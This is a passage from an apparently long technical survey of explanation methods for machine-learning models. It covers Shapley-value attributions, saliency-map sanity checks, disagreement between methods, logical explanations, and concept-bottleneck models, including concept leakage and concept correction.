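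If salary and seniority are independent, the second term is zero and the coefficient of salary gives the whole difference. Otherwise the coefficient can be badly misleading. For example, if two inputs are always equal (x₂ = x₁), the models x₁, x₂, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ produce the same output for every case in the data, but their coefficients for x₂ are 0, 1, ½ and −2. A person who sees −2 may conclude that x₂ counts against an applicant, yet applicants with a higher x₂ always get a higher score, because x₁ rises by the same amount and 3 − 2 = 1.

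An input can warrant a large coefficient without being informative by itself. A model that estimates the weight of a lorry's cargo might subtract the empty lorry's weight from the loaded lorry's weight. The empty weight may be unrelated to the cargo's weight, so a person might reasonably mark it as irrelevant, but removing it would make the estimate much less accurate.

Definitions of importance can disagree even when the inputs are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP value of input i in a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the coefficient and μᵢ is the input's average. An applicant with an average salary therefore gets a score of zero for salary, however large the coefficient.

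### Two sets of Shapley values for one prediction

The Shapley formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S), the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. One option is to draw the unknown inputs from their overall distribution, which gives an interventional Shapley value. This ignores the known inputs, so it breaks any correlation between known and unknown inputs. A conditional Shapley value preserves the correlation by drawing the unknown inputs from cases that match the known ones.

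Suppose a model computes f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 0 with probability one half, and otherwise both are 1. The person wants an explanation of the output for (1, 1), which is 1.

| Known inputs | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. The expected output stays at ½ if the correlation is broken, because x₂ = 1 then gives no information about x₁. If the correlation is kept, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1.

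Two inputs can be revealed in two orders. In both columns, if x₁ comes first, it raises the expected output from ½ to 1 and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ comes first and the correlation is broken, x₂ adds 0 and x₁ then adds ½. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ a value of ½ and x₂ a value of 0. If x₂ comes first and the correlation is kept, x₂ adds ½ and x₁ then adds 0, so averaging gives each input a value of ¼.

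Suppose a person sees ¼ next to x₂ and marks x₂ as irrelevant. The model never uses x₂, so there is nothing to correct. If the system retrains the model on copies of the data with random values for x₂, the model already predicts every copy correctly. The score for x₂ on the original data will still be ¼, and the person may conclude that the system ignored their feedback.

A system that pushes the score itself towards zero does more harm. For any model f on these data, the conditional value of x₂ at (1, 1) is ¼ × [f(1, 1) − f(0, 0)]. This is zero only if the model gives the same output for both cases, which destroys its accuracy.

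The same formula shows that conditional values cannot distinguish a model that reads x₁ from one that reads x₂. If x₁ stands for "wolf" and x₂ for "snow", and the two always occur together, the person needs to find out which one the model reads. Interventional values do separate the models, giving ½ and 0 for the first and 0 and ½ for the second. Calculating them requires the model's outputs for wolves without snow, which never appear in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, describes a long dispute over which values to use. One side objects that conditional values confuse association with causation, and the other that interventional values depend on the model's behaviour in unrealistic cases.

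Conditional values can still be useful in audits. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which a lender discriminates by neighbourhood. If a model takes only the postcode as input, a conditional score for ethnicity can reveal that the postcode acts as a proxy for it. The right response is then to change how the model uses the postcode, which marking ethnicity as irrelevant would not do.

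A reader who knows which tool produced a score may still not know which kind of score it is. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the paper that introduced SHAP defined its scores with the conditional version but in practice approximated them with the interventional one.

### What the scores leave out

Even if the person and the system agree on the definition, the score may not contain what the person wants to know. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a broad class of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over some reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the scores separate in the same way. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which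 adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input.

A small example shows why such scores can fail. Three models each have one input, which takes the values 0 to 4 equally often, and the person wants to know how each model's output would change if the input rose from 2 to 3.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Average | Score at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
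| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When a model has only one input, a complete method must assign that input the whole gap between the output and the average, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for all three models. Yet raising the input to 3 increases A's output, decreases B's and leaves C's unchanged. The score compares the current output with an average over distant cases, so it need not reflect how the output changes near the current input.

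The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that bend like these, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the reference data extend beyond the neighbourhood the person is asking about, so that distant outputs can change the average. Under these assumptions, if a rule uses the scores to decide whether a model has some local behaviour, its rates of correctly detecting the behaviour and correctly ruling it out add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which random guessing also achieves. The result extends to advising people how to change a decision and to finding out whether a model relies on a spurious input such as snow.

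This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the scores are useless for every trained network. Many networks may behave more regularly than the worst case, but a person who sees only the scores cannot tell whether their network does.

Bilodeau and colleagues also note that gradients predict the effect of very small changes, and that the scores can be informative if the model is known to be linear. For other models, the direct approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model on many altered inputs. This takes about 20,000 evaluations in one of their examples, which may be quick if the model is small. For explanation-based interaction, this suggests asking the person what they want to find out before choosing an explanation.

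### Do the scores depend on the model at all?

An explanation method can also fail in a more basic way, by producing much the same picture whatever the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that mark the important pixels of an image. First they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Then they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

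Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every layer was randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, so a person who corrected one would be correcting an outline of the picture.

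After randomisation, the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, so someone looking at them could easily have taken them for sensible explanations. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar. But when the scores' signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Later work has made these tests harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. The similarity measure matters too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared one method's maps with the originals. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests that nothing had changed, but their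 structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves structural similarity out of its own tests, citing evidence from 2023 that such scores can stay deceptively high because features of the input survive the randomisation. Failing a sanity check is therefore a reason for suspicion, and passing one shows only that the scores depend on the model in some way.

### How often methods disagree

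Because the methods define importance differently, one would expect them to disagree, and practitioners report that they do. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. All but one thought the raw values could not be compared across methods. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

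Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

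Much of the disagreement on the defendants' data matches differences in what the methods are defined to measure. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity to small changes, agreed strongly. So did Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, which both measure a contribution to the output. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The four methods seem to be measuring two different quantities rather than measuring one quantity unreliably.

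Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to students, researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When one of the two explanations came from SHAP, they chose it 66.7% of the time.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement between methods to how they treat correlated inputs and interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, and x₂ is −1 or 1 equally often. Averaged over all cases, x₁ has no effect, so a method that ignores interactions gives it a score of zero, while one that counts them in full gives it 3x₁x₂. If the data are split by x₂, both methods give 3x₁ when x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ is −1. On records of bicycle rentals,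 splitting the data into at most eight regions reduced the disagreement to between 2% and 16% of its original level. Splitting works best when effects change abruptly. Smooth changes may require many regions, and the person would have to keep track of which one applies.

Importance scores can differ even when everyone uses the same method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions on 24 datasets, and found that the scores differed between types. Scores also depend on how an input is encoded. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), replacing exact ages with age bands changed the SHAP score for age 3 to 14 times as much as the LIME score, relative to the total of all scores. However, LIME scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP scores between repeated runs. SHAP's larger response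 to the encoding may come partly from how it defines a score, so it is not necessarily a defect.

Correlated inputs also make the ranking depend on chance. If two inputs are nearly identical, a model may learn to rely on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) at the same time. They propose averaging SHAP scores over many models. This gives steadier scores, but it doesn't show which of the two inputs a particular model uses, which a person needs to know to correct that model.

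*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a new predictor from each method's explanations and checks how closely it matches the original model. SHAP came first and LIME last, with a gap of 0.258 in R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. But one of the main ways of building the predictor is to add up the scores, and SHAP scores, unlike LIME's, add up to the output by definition. The test is informative for reconstructing predictions, but it does not show that SHAP is better for finding out what a small change would do.

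### Explanations with guarantees

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors go further, arguing that Shapley values are the wrong basis for explaining decisions that affect people and that explanations should come with logical guarantees. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the problem with a two-input model in which all four input combinations are equally likely.

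| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

At (1, 1), the value of x₁ guarantees an output of 1 regardless of x₂, so the smallest sufficient set is {x₁}. But the Shapley value of x₁ is 0, while that of x₂ is 0.25. The average output is 0.75, which becomes 1 if only x₁ is known and 1.25 if only x₂ is known. Revealing x₁ first adds 0.25 and revealing it second subtracts 0.25, for an average of 0. Revealing x₂ first adds 0.5 and revealing it second adds nothing, for an average of 0.25.

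The arithmetic is correct, and x₂ does affect the average output when x₁ is unknown, but that is little help to a person who wants to know why the model gave this output. Seeing a positive score for x₂, they might try to correct x₂, although changing it alone could not alter the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also reports misleading rankings on publicly available classifiers, so the problem is not confined to examples designed to show it.

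Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score that keeps the Shapley formula but bases v(S) on whether the inputs in S are sufficient for the prediction. If v(S) is 1 when they are and 0 when they are not, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.

The main practical objection is the amount of computation required. Proving that a set is sufficient means ruling out every exception among the possible inputs, and Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, acknowledge this as a drawback of the logical approach. Teso and colleagues note that repeated delays in interactive use can drive people away. They also wrote in their overview that no one had yet used explanations of this kind in explanation-based interaction.

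Another difficulty is that a smallest set can include most of the inputs. In the main example of Marques-Silva and Huang, a decision tree with four inputs, the only smallest set contains three of them. There can also be many smallest sets. Suppose that a model answers yes if at least six of eleven conditions hold, and all eleven do. Any six conditions are then sufficient, which gives 462 different explanations. Showing only one leaves out the other 461, but 462 explanations are too many for a person to take in.

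A logical definition also requires a choice between counting only real inputs and counting all possible ones. For the model f = x₁, the smallest sufficient set at (1, 1) is {x₁} if every combination counts as possible. If only combinations in the data count, x₂ = 1 also guarantees the output, and {x₂} is an equally good explanation. Marques-Silva and Huang count every combination, which suits a person who wants to find out which inputs the model uses.

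An exact definition also helps only those who know it. A person who sees six of the eleven conditions may think that the model did not use the other five, or that the answer would change if one of the six failed. Neither is true, since ten conditions would still hold. The chart readers described earlier made similar mistakes with completely faithful explanations, so a guarantee of correctness is unlikely to prevent them. But an exact definition gives the system something definite to teach, such as "these six are enough, and others might be too", while a score whose definition varies between tools is harder to teach.

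## Tests on models: whether named concepts carry the meaning of their names

Developers of concept-based models attach labels, such as "hooked beak", to numbers inside the model. Explanations that use these labels seem to avoid the trouble with importance scores, because people already know the words. But the numbers may not behave as the labels suggest. Several groups have tested this by comparing the numbers with labelled data, or by changing the input and seeing how the numbers change. These tests can show that a label covers too much or too little, but not whether it would mislead a user.

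### Training on labelled concepts

The standard design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A network g turns an input x into a list of concept values, and a second part, f, computes the answer from that list alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Each training example needs labels for the answer and for every concept. A common test set, CUB, contains photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 properties, such as wing colour and beak length.

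Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels while g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts,

where λ sets how heavily concept mistakes count. Most models pass f a number between 0 and 1 for each concept instead of a plain yes or no.

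Concept accuracy is the share of a model's concept values that match the labels. High accuracy seems to show that the concepts carry the meaning of their names. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) grant that this seems sensible statistically, because a flexible enough model with enough unbiased labels should learn concepts that match the true ones.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report high concept accuracies, about 0.95 to 0.98, for a range of designs on three image datasets. But with 112 concepts per bird, an accuracy of 0.956 leaves about five wrong values per photograph.

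Equal concept accuracy can also hide differences between models. One design scored 0.956 on CUB's concepts under both joint and independent training, but it identified the species 70.8% of the time after joint training and 63.9% after independent training. The jointly trained model may have encoded extra information about the species in its concept values. Or its second part may have learned to handle the first part's mistakes, which the second part never sees during independent training. Concept accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

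*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary training requires a concept to be predictable from its variable, but not the reverse. A variable can therefore predict its concept perfectly and still contain other information. The paper's "minimal" models also require the variable to be predictable from the concept.

### Concept leakage and its measures

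Concept leakage occurs when a model's value for a concept carries information that the concept's name does not cover. It can arise when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor would then read the value as describing only how the tumour looks under the microscope, and miss the information about spread.

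This can happen even when concept accuracy is perfect. Suppose, for example, that a bird belongs to a group if it has a hooked beak, a red wing or both, and that all four combinations of these features are equally common.

| Hooked beak | Red wing | In the group | Model's value for "hooked beak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

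Counting values above 0.5 as "yes" gives the right beak label every time. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.4, which both count as "no", encodes the colour of the wing rather than anything about the beak, and the wing colour is enough to work out the answer.

Two comparisons detect this. Both use mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B on average. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes Cᵢ for the true label of a concept, Ĉᵢ for the model's variable and Y for the answer. The variable leaks information about the answer if

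I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

and about another concept Cⱼ if

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

In the bird example, the true beak label provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer, while the model's beak value provides 0.81 bits, enough to determine the answer completely. The true label provides no information about the wing, but the model's value provides half a bit.

Parisini and colleagues divide the difference in the first comparison by the total uncertainty about the answer, which gives a score from 0 to 1, here 0.62. Their score for leakage between concepts compares pairs of learned variables with the corresponding pairs of true labels. Both scores treat negative differences as zero. Subtracting totals can hide a leak because losses and gains can cancel out. If a variable loses some information about its own concept and gains an equal amount from elsewhere, the score can be zero.

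The terms are not settled either. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines leakage about the answer as I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the input contains information about the answer beyond what the concepts provide. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same quantity to describe an incomplete list of concepts. A list can be incomplete even if every value on it is correct and carries no extra information, so a report of "task leakage" may describe the model's variables or only the designer's choice of concepts. Researchers also disagree about whether some leakage is harmless.

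In their paper on name transfer, Marconato and colleagues define leakage through a prediction task that ought to be impossible. Let M be the model's concept variables and G the factors in the world that their names do not cover. The tester chooses a label Y that depends only on G, and varies G through interventions. Leakage is then

Λ = best average log-probability of Y when using M − best average log-probability of Y without M.

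They prove that

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G; Y).

The lower bound holds because a good enough predictor can use any information M contains about Y. The upper bound holds because a picture cannot contain more information about Y than the factors that determine Y do. If the model always assigns the same values to the same input, Λ equals the lower bound.

They also prove that Λ is zero when M carries no information about G. Variables that satisfy D1, the condition that each depends on its own concept alone, therefore do not leak. But a score of zero applies only to the chosen label Y. If Y depends on how far left an object is, the variables could encode its height in the picture and Λ would still be zero.

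### Digits and moving shapes

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) gave the first warnings in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They used explanation tools to see which parts of the input each concept relied on, and found nothing that corresponded to the concept's meaning. According to Galliamov and colleagues, independent training came closest to the design's goals and the other two training methods encoded extra information, but under all three the concepts often lacked a meaningful basis in the input. This evidence is uncertain because it consists of maps of important pixels, and it is unclear what such maps mean.

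Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to output two concepts for pictures of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from its two outputs alone whether a digit was odd or even. The pictures for this task included no fours or fives, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

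The first network was never trained on odd and even, but its values still carried information about them because a value between 0 and 1 reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A nine probably lies closer to that boundary than a zero does. The values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the pictures, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

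In a second experiment, three independent properties were each present or absent, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model concepts for only two of the properties. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Using only the true labels for those two properties, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely when exactly one of them is present. The model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept variables also predicted the missing third property, with an AUC of about 0.75.

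Adding a spare, unlabelled variable to absorb the missing property did not help, because the variable did not consistently capture it. Even with all three properties labelled, each variable predicted the other two with an AUC above 0.6, where 0.5 means no information.

The clearest demonstration uses dSprites, a set of pictures of a white shape on a black background. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues trained a concept-based model on the true shape, size and rotation of each object, with every object close to the centre of the picture. The model represented these concepts with five numbers, three for shape and one each for size and rotation. They then moved the objects around and tried to predict from the five numbers whether an object was near one corner.

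The leakage score was 80%, even though none of the names refers to position. Under the paper's definition for digits (twice the distance between the accuracy and one half), this corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. A person who saw "size: large" would not know that the number behind it might change when the object moved.

The position had hardly varied during training, so the model could not learn from the labels to ignore it. The test used unfamiliar pictures, so it does not imply equally large leaks on familiar ones. The digit experiment in *GlanceNets* has the same limit. The network learned its concepts only from fours and fives, and its values for other digits gave a leakage score of about 28%, equivalent to an accuracy of 64%.

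The team's own remedy is a model that detects and rejects unfamiliar inputs. It rejected about 85% of the test digits, and leakage fell to 2% on the digits and became negligible on dSprites. But the experiments assigned a random label to every rejected picture, so leakage was low mainly because the concept values were not used. Without the rejection step, leakage was about 30% on the digits and 98% on dSprites.

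### Leakage at equal accuracy

Newer tests compare models that score alike on the usual measures. Parisini and colleagues selected pairs with nearly identical accuracy on both concepts and answers. As an independent sign of leakage, they gave each model the true concept values and measured how far its accuracy fell short of what a second part trained on true concepts could reach.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy of the two models | Shortfall with true concepts |
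|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (synthetic table) | 0.993 and 0.995 | 0.000 and 0.301 |
| dSprites | 0.993 and 0.992 | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 and 0.674 |

The two models in the last row differed only in λ, which was 0.1 or 0.01. Both labelled every concept correctly, but the model with λ = 0.01 depended on information in its concept values that the true labels lack. In every pair, the information scores correctly identified the model that leaked more.

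Across larger sets of models, the score for leakage about the answer correlated with the shortfall at 0.72 on CUB and 0.49 on HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion photographs with 18 labelled concepts. An older measure, which trains extra networks to predict one concept from another's variable, correlated at 0.44 on CUB and −0.06 on HAM10K. The newer scores track the shortfall more closely, but on HAM10K they still leave most of the variation unexplained.

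Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Above about 10, the models either learned their task poorly or leaked more again. Models also leaked more when their concept variables could hold more information, for example when a variable could take any value instead of only values between 0 and 1.

Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with strict yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the data. A yes-or-no concept can also leak information through its errors. If a model wrongly predicts hooked beaks mainly for gulls, those errors carry information about which birds are gulls.

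### How a network organises its concepts

Leakage scores use only the concept values. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) examine the filters behind those values, which are the pattern detectors inside an image network. They sort the filters of one layer into groups that tend to be active together, then measure whether the filters in a group mostly respond to the same concept and whether the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. Their integrity score is the square root of the product of the two results, so it is high only if both are high.

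One study compared a standard concept-based model with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. On CUB, the embedding model had higher concept accuracy (0.915 against 0.908) but lower integrity (0.362 against 0.500). It also had higher accuracy and lower integrity on photographs of animals. On photographs of celebrities, it scored slightly higher on both measures.

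Each figure comes from a single training run, and the differences in concept accuracy are below 0.01. The score also depends heavily on how many groups the researchers choose. For a model they designed, it was 0.693 with 8 groups and 0.383 with 64. Huang and colleagues caution that a high score does not show that the filters respond to the intended evidence. A group of filters could, for example, respond consistently to the twig on which a species usually perches.

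The list of names can also lack a concept that matters. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem in *Concept frustration* with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but going down into the Earth shortens both, which the traveller can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

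The researchers detect such conflicts by comparing two named concepts with an unnamed direction in the network's internal state. Each pair among the three has a positive or negative similarity, weighted by how much it matters for the task. The trio is "frustrated" if the sign for the two named concepts differs from the product of their signs with the unnamed direction. In the traveller's case, the two distances oppose each other, so their sign is negative. Both also oppose depth, and the product of those two negative signs is positive, so the trio is frustrated.

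On 600 synthetic datasets, a conflict between a missing concept and the named ones made concept-based models less accurate and distorted the relations between their named concepts. An ordinary network did equally well whether the missing concept conflicted with the named ones or reinforced them, so the conflict had not made the task itself harder.

The evidence from real data is weaker. One test was about sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the named concepts and intensity of sentiment as the missing one. Another was about telling gulls from terns. In both, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two, with p = 0.0488. That is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from ten training runs on overlapping data, which makes it even less convincing.

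### The right part of the picture

A variable that means "tail colour" should depend on the tail. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of photographs and measured how much each concept value changed. On CUB, covering the relevant body part changed the value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was hidden, apparently by inferring it from the head and body. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon", the gap was wider, with changes of 0.144 for relevant regions and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

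The name is too narrow here, because the variable also responds to the head and body. It also implies that the model observed the tail, which it may not have done. This hardly matters for a typical bird, but if a bird had an unusual tail, the explanation would describe a typical tail for that kind of bird, not its actual one.

Such substitutions are easy when concepts occur together, as wolves and snow did in the husky experiment. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions steadier.

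Raman and colleagues also drew pictures in which the shape in one place gave no clue to the shape in another. A seven-layer network trained on these labelled every concept correctly, and its concept value moved by 0.500 when they covered the relevant shape but only 0.052 when they covered an unrelated one. Even with this variety, they could move a concept value by the maximum possible amount by searching for the most damaging pixel changes outside the relevant region. Such changes would rarely arise by accident, so the covering test is more informative for ordinary use. Two newer designs resisted the pixel changes somewhat better, but a concept embedding model did worse on the covering test, moving by 0.380 for the relevant shape and 0.355 for an unrelated one.

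Huang and colleagues removed the background instead. On CUB, the standard model's concept accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.853, and its species accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.360. With 112 concepts per bird, the drop in concept accuracy means about 16 wrong values instead of 10. Some of that drop may be because photographs without backgrounds are unusual. In another case, they covered the relevant parts of a hummingbird, and several of the affected concept values went up. Two of the four concepts shown were then wrong, but the model still named the species correctly, so a person checking only the answer would not have noticed the errors.

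### Concepts found after training

Some models learn concepts without being given labels for them. Part-prototype networks explain a prediction by showing a patch of a training picture that the new picture resembles, and the viewer decides what the patch stands for. The network measures resemblance as closeness in its internal space, which need not match what people see. Marconato and colleagues note in *GlanceNets*, citing an audit from 2021, that a prototype may respond to things unrelated to the example it displays. Their later paper on name transfer mentions known cases in which learned concepts respond to parts of the input with no obvious meaning. A viewer shown a patch containing a beak will probably call it "beak", even if the network is matching the blurred leaves behind the beak.

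Other tools look for named concepts inside a finished network. TCAV, an early one, trains a simple classifier on examples of each concept to find a direction in the network's internal state. The direction can only be as specific as those examples. If every picture for "striped" shows a zebra on grass and every counterexample shows a beach, the direction may separate grass from sand. The person who chose the pictures also chose the name, so testing whether the name fits requires a second set of pictures, such as striped shirts and plain horses.

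Sparse autoencoders don't need examples of particular concepts. They rewrite a network's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list. A person or a language model then names each direction, typically after looking at the inputs that activate it most. Parisini and colleagues observe in *Concept frustration* that such directions often mix several meanings. A label based on the strongest activations can therefore be right for those inputs but wrong for inputs that activate the direction less, much as "hooked beak" was right above 0.5 but hid the wing colour below it. The mixing also affects their frustration score, which uses the unnamed direction that conflicts most with two named concepts. That direction may not correspond to any single property that a person could add to the list of named concepts.

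## Tests on models: what happens when a concept is corrected

In a concept-based model, a person can respond to an explanation by overwriting a concept value. Suppose a model predicts a list of concepts from a photograph of a bird, including "black wings: no", and computes the species from that list. The user sees that the wings are black and changes the value to "yes". The system then reruns only the part of the model that computes the species, using the edited list, and shows the new answer. The model itself doesn't change, so it may make the same mistake about the next black-winged bird.

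The system has to turn the "yes" into a number before the model can use it. If concept values run from 0 to 1, the system enters a 1. For models whose values have no limits, Espinosa Zarlenga enters 5 for "yes" and −5 for "no". In CUB, the bird dataset, the 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour, and tests often correct a whole group at once. A correction can also serve as a hint, as when a radiologist notices bone spurs on an X-ray and enters them before the model has processed the image.

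### Corrections copied from the labels

In most tests of concept correction, a program makes the corrections instead of a person, by copying the true labels from the dataset. Galliamov and colleagues pick groups of concepts at random, overwrite them with the true labels and measure how often the model then gets the answer right. They do this five times and plot the average accuracy against the number of groups corrected.

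Researchers read a rising curve as a sign of shared meaning. If the model's variable for "black wings" stood for something else, setting it to the true value could easily make the answer worse. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the curve as a practical test of whether a model uses concepts as the experts who labelled them would. Galliamov and colleagues take a steady rise as proof that their models really use concepts. They attribute the dips that some jointly trained models showed partway along the curve to leakage.

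The curve can rise for other reasons, though. In the usual version of CUB, all photographs of a species share the same labels, so a bird photographed from behind may still carry the label "striped breast" (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*). *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple linear classifier can identify every species from these labels alone. Correcting the full list therefore gives the model a description that fits only one species, whatever the photograph shows.

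Corrections can work even on internal values that nobody trained to predict a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga took 22 values inside an ordinary network and trained the network to name the right species when the true concept labels replaced them, without penalizing wrong concept predictions. The network's accuracy rose as more of these labels replaced its own values. The values it produced by itself matched the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for models trained on the concept labels. Rising accuracy is good evidence that a model responds properly to a person's corrections, but weaker evidence that the person can rely on the values the model displays.

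### When a true correction spoils a right answer

Correcting a concept can do harm even when the model's concept names and rule are correct. In the earlier example, a bird belongs to the group if it has a hooked beak, a red wing or both. One bird has a red wing and an ordinary beak, but the model predicts a hooked beak and no red wing. The model still places the bird in the group, but if someone corrects only the beak, the model wrongly excludes it.

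| Values used | Hooked beak | Red wing | In the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Model's prediction | 1 | 0 | yes |
| After correcting the beak only | 0 | 0 | no |
| After correcting the wing only | 1 | 1 | yes |
| After correcting both | 0 | 1 | yes |

The model starts with the right answer because its two mistakes cancel out. Correcting only the beak leaves the wing mistake in place, so the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the wing as well makes the answer right again. A person who stops after correcting the beak may wrongly conclude that the model's "hooked beak" concept has an odd meaning.

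How much this matters depends on how the mistakes occur. Suppose all four combinations of features are equally common and the model gets each feature wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Correcting every beak then reduces wrong answers from 9.5% to 5%. But if the model's only mistake is sometimes swapping the two features, all its answers are right to begin with and correcting beaks alone can only introduce errors, so a dip in the accuracy curve does not prove leakage.

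### The case for harmless leakage

Most research treats leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless, and that it is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. For instance, the cancer model with no concept for spread would lose accuracy if no information about spread could leak into its other values.

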